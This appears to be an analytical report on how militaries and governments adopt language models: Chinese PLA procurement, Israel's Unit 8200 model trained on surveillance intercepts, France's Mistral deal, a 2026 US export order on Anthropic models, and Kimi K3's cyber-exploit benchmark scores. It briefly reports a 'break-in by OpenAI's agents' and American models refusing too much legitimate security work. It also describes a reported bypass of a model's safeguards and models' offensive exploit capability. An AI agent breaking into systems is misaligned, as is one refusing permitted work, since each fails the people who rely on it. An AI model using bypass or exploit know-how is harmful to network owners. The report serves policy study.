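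Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no technical means of enforcing it on someone else's computer. At two bytes each, ChatBIT's 13 billion weights take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a single AI chip. ChatBIT is therefore evidence that a military laboratory could adapt an American model cheaply. We can infer very little from it about the quality of Chinese intelligence analysis in 2024, and by late 2026 the model is only of historical interest.

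Recorded Future (2025), a US company that studies security threats, judged that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. By then Chinese models had become the usual choice in the notices, though some of these may still be built on American models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B" and a version of Qwen in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its own larger model, R1. If the laboratory meant that model, it was using Meta's work a year after ChatBIT, perhaps without thinking of it as American.

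Newer papers describe more specialised tools. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, and NDTV reported the findings in *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They used code summaries from an OpenAI model to train a Chinese model to run entirely inside military networks. At the Academy of Military Sciences, researchers ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. These simulations are a harder test than a list of questions, but they omit many of the problems that can occur at sea.

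Some of the technical claims are doubtful. One paper that Cheung and Lau summarise puts DeepSeek at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, although OpenAI has never published that size. Researchers at an army artillery academy recommend DeepSeek's V3 for small platforms because they consider it more compact than R1. But DeepSeek made R1 by post-training the V3 base model, so both have 671 billion weights. The academy may have had a smaller version in mind, but either full-size model would be hard to fit on a drone.

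The clearest account of actual use comes from a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. According to Cheung and Lau, he said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. The team works in a design office, where a wrong answer can be caught before anything is built.

### Does the army have something better?

Chinese developers must sometimes have better models than they have released, because every model exists for a while before its release. Alibaba has also sold access to some of its largest Qwen models without publishing their weights. It is harder to tell whether the PLA has a model well ahead of those the public can use.

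McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. The notices are consistent with this, since a unit with access to a much better secret model would have little reason to ask for Kimi or Qwen to write its software. But a state could keep such a model from ordinary units, as intelligence agencies do with other secrets, so the notices don't rule one out.

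The chips in the notices point the same way. For its work with DeepSeek-70B, the laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s. DeepSeek has said that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. Sixteen chips would need

2,800,000 / 16 = 175,000 hours,

or about 20 years. They are enough to run or adapt a medium-sized model, but nowhere near enough to train a leading one.

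The PLA may have far more chips elsewhere, or rent them. In July 2024 a unit requested 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could also provide older Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot estimate from public notices how many American chips the PLA uses. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that security concerns prevent the PLA from relying on American chips. Many notices require Chinese technology, but others specify Nvidia. A US congressional commission reported in November 2026 that Chinese processors still lag and that the PLA is trying to get around export controls, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

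The House committees found a possible way for the PLA to get unreleased models. People associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which the committees link to signals intelligence and cyber espionage, visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. IANS notes that the committees did not say what the visitors discussed.

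The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that, according to an American developer, Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The PLA can download that model, so the bureau did not need a private channel to get a strong one. The visitors might have wanted help installing it, an early look at its successor or something unrelated to language models.

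The evidence suggests that the Chinese army relies on commercial models, perhaps with a short head start on some of them. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, foreign researchers could no longer download and test the model named in a notice, so they would know less about what the army was getting.

### Israel's model trained on intercepted Arabic

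Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, has used training data that a rival cannot download. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian, reported that the unit was training a language model on millions of Arabic conversations obtained through surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. The material included telephone calls and text messages, according to the Guardian's report in the Irish Examiner, *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*.

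Intercepts are useful training data because they contain spoken Arabic. Most formal Arabic writing uses the standard language, but people talk in dialects that can differ from it in everyday words and grammar. "I want" is *urīdu* in standard Arabic and *biddi* in much of the Levant. A model trained mostly on books and news reports may therefore handle phone calls badly even if it handles newspapers well. The Jerusalem Post reports that the unit wanted the model to understand Palestinian and Lebanese dialects.

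The project aimed to build a chatbot that could answer officers' questions about people under surveillance and find patterns in the large volume of intercepted communications. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, said in a public talk that he had overseen the project. He said his team had tried to gather all the data the state had ever had in Arabic.

The evidence that the tool works is much weaker. +972 described the model as still under development, while the Guardian wrote that the unit had trained it to understand spoken Arabic. These accounts are compatible, because a model may complete a round of training long before it is fit for officers to use. Neither report establishes that the finished chatbot was in service.

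Unit 8200 has not disclosed which base model it used or where it trained its model, but it did use foreign computing for its intercepts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* cites leaked files suggesting that much of the unit's sensitive data was stored in Microsoft data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services in September 2025. Storing recordings in Microsoft's data centres does not mean that the unit trained the model there, but an agency with unique data can still depend on an outside supplier to store and process it.

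Mistakes by such a tool could put people in prison. *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) cites experts who warn that these systems can worsen biases and are prone to error. According to the investigation, as republished in AURDIP's *Israel is building a ChatGPT-like tool weaponizing surveillance of Palestinians*, the model could also speed up incrimination and arrest.

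Even an accurate model would raise many false alarms if it searched a whole population's calls for a rare threat. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations concern a planned attack, and that the model flags 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would find 99 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms:

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%.

Only about one in a hundred flagged conversations would involve a real threat. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever real threats are much rarer than the model's errors. Officers could listen to every flagged conversation, but that would take up much of the time the tool was meant to save. If they trusted the model instead, most of the people they suspected would be innocent.

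A chatbot can also make up a statement and attribute it to someone. An officer can check the answer against a recording if the recording was in the prompt, but if the chatbot is drawing on what it learned in training, there may be no specific call to check the answer against.

### France's agreement with Mistral

France gave more weight to control over the supplier. In December 2025 its Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded Mistral a framework agreement, which sets general terms for later orders, and announced it in January 2026. The agreement lets all the armed forces and the ministry's directorates and services use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers some associated public bodies, including the atomic energy commission (CEA), the aerospace research centre (ONERA) and the navy's hydrographic service. The ministry's agency for defence AI, AMIAD, manages the agreement.

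The ministry said the tools would run on French infrastructure so it could keep control of its data. With the models on its own machines, it does not have to send prompts abroad, and a foreign government cannot cut off its access by ordering an American company to do so. AMIAD's classified supercomputer near Paris, Asgard, has 1,024 Nvidia chips and is an obvious candidate for the most sensitive work, though "French infrastructure" could also include ordinary ministry servers or a French company's data centre.

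If Asgard's chips are at least as fast as those DeepSeek used, it could complete a training run of V3's size in about 2,700 hours, or less than four months. The same run would take 20 years on the PLA laboratory's sixteen chips. France could therefore adapt large models on secret data, and perhaps train a fairly capable one of its own. But V3 dates from December 2024, and the leading companies now use far more computing power.

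France gives up some quality in exchange for control, since Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones in public tests. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, including Mistral Large 3 from December 2025, so a rival can download a model close to what French officers may be using. The ministry's advantage would have to come from its own data, further training or the way its staff use the tools. French control also doesn't extend to the design of the hardware, since the chips in Asgard are American designs.

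The agreement is stronger evidence than a Chinese notice because the ministry has chosen a supplier and has the right to use its products. It does not show how many officers use them or for what purpose, and soldiers who have permission to use a model may have no reason to do so.

### Four differences between the cases

| | China | Israel | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mostly Chinese open-weight models; Llama in earlier work | Undisclosed | Mistral |
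| Secret data | Models on internal networks; some research prototypes trained on military material | Intercepted calls and texts used for training | Ministry data stays on French infrastructure; no known training on secrets |
| Computing power | Chinese and Nvidia chips; total unknown | Intercepts reportedly on Microsoft's cloud; training site unknown | French infrastructure, including a machine with 1,024 Nvidia chips |
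| Adoption | Requests since at least 2024; few confirmed uses | Under development in March 2025 | Access for the whole ministry agreed by January 2026 |

Of the three models, only Israel's is valuable mainly for knowledge that a rival would have to steal. It is also the most narrowly useful, because training on intercepts from Gaza and the West Bank does little to help a model translate Persian or write software. Unit 8200 would have to repeat this training to move to a better base model.

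### Why a weaker model may be worth more

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes the date a model's weights become available from the later date an actor can use them effectively. In the paper's framework, a state has the capability after a public release once it has either obtained an adequate substitute by its own means or put the released model to work, whichever comes first. A military that is slow to adopt a model it is free to download can therefore lose much of the benefit.

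A simple sum shows how much the delay can matter. Let *v* be the hours a model saves each worker per month, ℓ the months before the workers start using it, and *t* the months since it became available. The total saving per worker after the start is

*v*(*t* − ℓ).

Suppose one army has a model that saves each worker 10 hours a month but takes 24 months to introduce, while another has a model that saves 7 hours a month and takes 6 months to introduce. After three years, the first army has saved 120 hours per worker and the second 210. The first army does not catch up until month 66, and by then both would probably have replaced their models several times.

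Introducing a weaker model early helps with translation, reports and software, where a slightly worse tool is still useful. Some other tasks require a minimum level of capability. If only the better model can break into a well-defended network, an army gains nothing for this task by having introduced the weaker one early.

Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of CSET think China is taking a faster route to military AI than the United States. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises their *Foreign Affairs* article, which describes PLA experiments with unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking and target acquisition. According to Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, they argue that China is relying on incremental gains and "not waiting for AI breakthroughs".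 Beijing subsidises companies that adapt civilian products for military use, while American defence procurement has long been slow. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA requests from 2023 and 2024, also points to China's use of prototypes and short acquisition timelines.

In 2026 the Pentagon put commercial models on a platform open to three million people and replaced Claude on most of its classified systems within about six months. No public source records a change of that size in the PLA. Secrecy must explain some of this difference, but a long list of Chinese experiments is poor evidence that China is ahead in daily use.

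### What slows the Chinese army down

China's procurement system favours suppliers that may be slow to change. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the army still led, making up eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards. Cheung and Lau found that private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts, and describe state firms as slower to adapt to new technology. The studies cover different contracts and years, so private firms may have been first to sell language models in a market that state firms otherwise dominate.

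The CSET study also found 1,560 organisations with at least one award. Of these, 338 had two or more and the other 78 per cent had only one. A wide field of suppliers can produce many ideas quickly, but it can also leave an army with hundreds of small systems that cannot exchange data. Corruption adds delay, because officers who see colleagues go to prison over contracts have a reason to sign new ones slowly. In 2023 the PLA department that buys equipment asked for reports of wrongdoing in procurement going back to 2017, and its former head lost his post as defence minister that October.

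Chinese military researchers have doubts about the models. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations in which response times varied, others could not reliably repeat the results under network stress, and samples were too small to support firm conclusions. V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Some researchers also worry about data leaks and tampering. Testing for these faults takes time, but an army that skips the tests may have to withdraw the tool after an accident.

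Militaries may find useful data harder to obtain than models. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has few recent combat records of its own for training a model on how operations go wrong. Exercises and simulations can fill part of the gap, but they reflect their designers' assumptions. American and Israeli forces have many more records of recent combat, but much of this material comes from wars against weaker opponents and may mislead a planner thinking about Taiwan.

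In the invented example, the army with the weaker model loses its advantage at the three-year mark if its delay grows from 6 months to about 19. It is hard to tell whether the PLA's delay is closer to 6 or 19 months, because the notices give the date of the request but hardly any public record shows when units began to use what they had asked for.

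## The eighteen days in June 2026 when Washington restricted foreign access

Most American allies depend on American companies for their most capable models, though France has a national supplier in Mistral. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and withdrew the whole order on 30 June.

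### The letter and the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, had been out for three days. Fable 5 was public, but only the cyber defenders in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, it required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", with criminal and civil penalties for failing to comply.

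The Commerce Department usually controls a product by publishing a rule that applies to every seller. It can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public comment, and the department does not publish the letter. It has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but a letter covering every foreigner was new.

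American export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore applied to a French ministry, a Canadian programmer working in Seattle and some of Anthropic's researchers.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address, a payment card or a location does not prove citizenship. Blocking connections from abroad would have missed foreigners in the United States and cut off Americans travelling abroad.

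Many requests also reach a model through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company may have built the model into internal tools and agents that its foreign staff use. Anthropic might see only that an American firm had sent a request, even if an employee in another country had typed it. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

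### Why the department treated access as an export

When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the customer sends a prompt and gets an answer while the weights stay on a server, so it is not obvious what has been exported. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the export could be the weights, the answers or the access itself.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's staff. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein notes that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

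Some answers could also count as exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and cyberattack tools can be controlled items. Working attack code sent to a user abroad might therefore need a licence, while a translated recipe would not. This argument justifies a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop the dangerous answers.

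Lutnick's letter treated access itself as the export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought the department did not yet have that power.

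Under the June 2026 order, Britain needed the same licence as Russia. An earlier rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, had placed controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but given eighteen close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

The letter cited two legal grounds: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might end up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls it odd to base a worldwide ban on a rule about a short list of countries. It also suggests that Anthropic might qualify for the regulations' exemption for some widely distributed software.

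Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never rule on that argument. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order before it went out and that no such review had been needed.

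### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick wrote that the models might be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not say what had prompted this fear. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass resulted in the "operability of a cyber weapon".

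Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the reported method worked only in a narrow case and that other public models could find the same software flaws without any bypass. It argued that no company could release a new model if such a finding were enough for a recall, since every known safeguard has some weakness.

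Anthropic later tested this claim and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, identified the same flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 to get these results.

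Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what was in Amazon's report, so they cannot rule out that someone could have extended the method to harder tasks. But the government published no evidence that anyone had, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the reported flaws. Still, an official who had just learned of a way past the safeguards on a model with Mythos's skills had reason to want time to check.

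The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also interrupts harmless programming work more often and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 was slightly more restricted when customers regained access.

### Who lost access and what they could use instead

| Group | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | After the order ended |
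|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users in any country | No Fable 5 | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 from 1 July |
| Approved US organisations | No Mythos 5 | Mythos 5, also for their foreign staff | Mythos 5 |
| Foreign Glasswing partners | No Mythos 5 | No Mythos 5 | Anthropic still discussing access with the government on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only | No licence needed |

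Most people lost little, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still worked and few organisations can have depended heavily on Fable 5 after only three days. But Woodward and Rogoyski write that some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task. This could have happened even at a company where nobody had chosen Fable 5, if its system automatically switched to a supplier's newest model.

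Cyber defenders had more to lose, because they used Mythos 5 for work that an ordinary model may refuse. Some National Security Agency analysts lost access to it, although the order was meant to keep the models from foreign intelligence services. Glasswing also had foreign partners, but no public list shows which allied agencies had Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says the loss of access stunted allies' cyber capabilities but gives no example.

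The letter of 26 June, which Axios quotes, lifted the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos* (Reddie, 2026) also mentions government agencies. For those few days, access depended more on a person's employer than on nationality, which the order had singled out. A French engineer at a listed American firm could use Mythos 5 again, while a French government team defending the same kind of network could not.

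On the same day, OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, so foreign customers could not switch to it instead. OpenAI did this at the government's request, without a formal order.

Lutnick withdrew the controls after Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic was still consulting the government about foreign Glasswing partners after the legal requirement ended, so the most restricted model still needed Washington's approval.

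Five US senators warned in August that such uncertainty would push customers towards Chinese models. They wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), though other news may have moved the price. In their more direct example, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate a July break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models refused too many of the requests. The refusals came from safeguards rather than export law, but the case shows that a Chinese model could already replace American ones for at least one kind of urgent security work.

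### Why most states cannot train their own

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that the order demonstrated a risk that had been theoretical. A government can withdraw a model that allies use over the internet within hours, and the supplier cannot refuse. If such models become important for defending power stations and hospitals, dependence on them becomes a security problem. They think almost no state can solve this by training its own model. Their paper is a draft that has not been peer reviewed, and some of its cost estimates come from a consultancy.

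The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries, in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At the faster rate, it rises about 43-fold in three years:

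3.5³ ≈ 43.

If this trend continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips already costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity. A state would also have to hire researchers whom the leading companies pay very well.

Matching an older model gets cheaper. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a state can afford only 1/*r* of the computing that a leader used, it has to wait about

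8 log₂ *r* months

before that smaller amount is enough. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. If electricity is a fair guide to computing power, Britain could use Isambard to match a model from such a cluster after 37 to 41 months. More efficient chips would shorten the wait, while methods that the leading companies keep secret would lengthen it. By then the leaders would have moved on.

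Heavy spending has not ended the United Arab Emirates' reliance on American chips. The country has reportedly put some $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and it has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. But to get the chips, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

One objection is that the June restrictions were a response to a security scare, not an attempt to pressure allies. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read them as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, and he has a good case, since Americans lost the models too. But Woodward and Rogoyski's argument does not depend on hostile intent, because an allied hospital that needs a model is no better off if Washington cut off access without considering allies.

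Another objection is that controls on software always fail eventually. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000 because the knowledge spread anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a control that fails slowly can still harm a state locked out for a year during rapid progress, before it catches up. They concede that they are generalising from one case and that June may prove an aberration. The order showed how quickly access can disappear, but losing a three-day-old model for eighteen days is weak evidence of what a long cut-off from every American supplier would do.

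### Guarantees, home computing, open weights and pooling

**Access guarantees.** Woodward and Rogoyski want allied governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if access fails. This is their only proposal that could preserve access to the best models. The annex of 26 June shows that officials can write exemptions within two weeks, so they could agree on a list of allied cyber agencies in advance. The guarantees would be hard to enforce, however, because a president who sees an emergency can break a predecessor's promise. A clause in a commercial contract may bring compensation, but it cannot make the supplier disobey an export order.

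The history of satellite navigation suggests that allies will not rely on promises alone. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A guarantee may also come with conditions, as the Emirates found.

A government can install models in its own data centres for sensitive work and essential services, so that nobody abroad can switch the service off, as with France's Mistral models. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier training programme. Much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which repairs are most urgent, does not need the newest model.

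This protects a state from a sudden stop but not from falling behind. The state still needs someone to provide the weights, and if the model is closed and American, sending each new version abroad could require a licence. New chips may need one too. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracks have a foreign partner, usually an American one, and concluded that building data centres mostly moves the dependence to another layer. That is a fair warning over several years but seems too gloomy for a short crisis, since installed chips keep working when a supplier stops delivering.

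A state that has stored a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, and can adapt it to its own language for a few million dollars. But it has to prepare in advance. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for running its large open-weight model Kimi K3, so a stored copy is little use to a ministry without a suitable data centre. Woodward and Rogoyski advise testing the switch to the stored model regularly, as a hospital tests its generator.

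Future releases are less certain. China could keep its next models private. In July 2026 there were reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An association writing on behalf of 179 founders and companies objected, as did Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others in a separate statement. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington. American restrictions might also make it harder for allies to use those models through American cloud companies. None of this would affect copies that states already hold, though those copies will become outdated.

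States can pool their money to build computing capacity that one could not afford alone. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, as part of a programme that aims to raise €200 billion. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, compared with 550,000 at Colossus 2, a single site belonging to Elon Musk's AI company. That is enough to train serious models, though the chips would be imported and European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

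Pooling would not have helped anyone in June, because shared sites take years to build. It would help if an estrangement from the United States lasted long enough for stored models to become outdated. The members would have to agree in advance whose work comes first in a crisis. Otherwise a small state would replace its dependence on Washington with dependence on whichever neighbour hosts the machines.

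A government with little money gets the most protection per pound from stored copies of open-weight models and a modest data centre, which it can use without anyone else's consent. Woodward and Rogoyski would spend on basic security before training any models. The AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which a defender can fix without a frontier model.

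### What allied governments have done since June

The French president warned publicly that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. The French armed forces already had an agreement with Mistral by then.

Britain has research talent but no frontier developer. Google DeepMind began in London but belongs to an American company. In June the government published a £1.1 billion hardware plan that includes a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. A group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, with release planned for late 2026. These projects fit Woodward and Rogoyski's advice, but they are not simply a response to the order. In January 2025 the government had promised to expand public computing, and in April 2026, two months before Lutnick's letter, it launched a £500 million investment phase for British AI firms.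 The government has not claimed in any official document that the country will match the American frontier.

Britain also kept working with Washington, for example on the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

Allied institutions have also stayed with American suppliers. By November, NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and Poland's national response team had all used models from OpenAI, which could receive the same kind of letter from the Commerce Department.

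## Kimi K3 and how closely it matched the closed cyber models

A government can store an open-weight model so that nobody else can switch it off, but it also needs to know how much less capable that model is than a closed one. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. British and American testers ran it on the same simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed in April, so the two models can be compared directly.

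Moonshot later released K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion weights, or about 4 per cent, are active for each token. Running K3 therefore requires enough memory for all the weights but only as much computation as a much smaller model.

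### The joint British and American assessment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published two main results on 23 July 2026 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One comes from ExploitBench, a test that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages.

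The model starts with a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working exploit. It has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write memory that should be off limits, then control the order in which the program carries out its instructions. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 24 per cent. CAISI (2026) had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). On average, these American models achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities. K3 did not achieve it on any, so all its points came from earlier milestones.

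On the 32-step cyber range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished one attempt in ten, while the two most reliable American models had finished six and seven in ten. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

They did not name the American models in the comparison. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 as the top two models on AISI's range chart that month. Both are proprietary, meaning the developer keeps the weights private, but only Sol was available to the public.

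### One finished attempt and nine others

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range, on 7 April. The open-weight developer Moonshot announced K3, which also finished it, 100 days later.

The averages suggest a longer lag. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). In a typical attempt, then, K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in early February, more than five months before K3. The attempt that K3 finished was far from typical. If it completed all 32 steps once and averaged 17 over ten attempts, the other nine averaged

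(10 × 17 − 32) / 9 ≈ 15 steps.

One completed attempt proves that K3 has all the skills the range requires. An attacker also cares how often the model succeeds, although on an undefended network repeated attempts can make up for poor reliability. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 70 per cent of the time needs two attempts to have a better than 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time needs 22. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, which is trivial for a state, though the larger K3 may cost more to run.

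A defended network is different because each failed attempt may alert the staff, who can then fix the weakness or shut the intruder out, so the difference between two attempts and 22 could decide whether the operation works.

Repetition also helps less with the hardest exploits. K3 scored zero out of 41 on arbitrary code execution. It may still be capable of it, since a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would score zero about one time in twenty. Even 7 per cent would be far below the 49 per cent that the leading American models achieved.

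### Safeguards, small samples and a single benchmark

The institutes tested the American models without the filters that ordinary customers face. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced security requests from those customers, while K3's safeguards blocked nothing in the joint assessment. For a hacker without approved access, K3 may have been more useful than a much more capable American model.

Ten attempts per model on the range is also a very small sample. K3 finished one and the best American model finished seven. If two equally good models finished eight of twenty attempts between them, the chance of K3 finishing no more than one would be about 1 per cent, so K3 was very probably less reliable. The same calculation for K3's one success and Mythos Preview's original three gives 29 per cent. On finished attempts alone, K3 could have been as good as Mythos Preview was in April, though its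 lower average suggests otherwise.

The institutes also placed K3 on a common scale of cyber ability, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves 10 per cent of a set of tasks would solve about 53 per cent with 400 more points. K3's position is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than those of other models, which are based on many kinds of task. ExploitBench is a browser test, so a model's score on it is only weak evidence of its ability at other kinds of hacking. Irregular found K3 strong on short tasks that included cryptographic attacks and forged certificates, neither of which ExploitBench covers.

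### GLM-5.3 a month later

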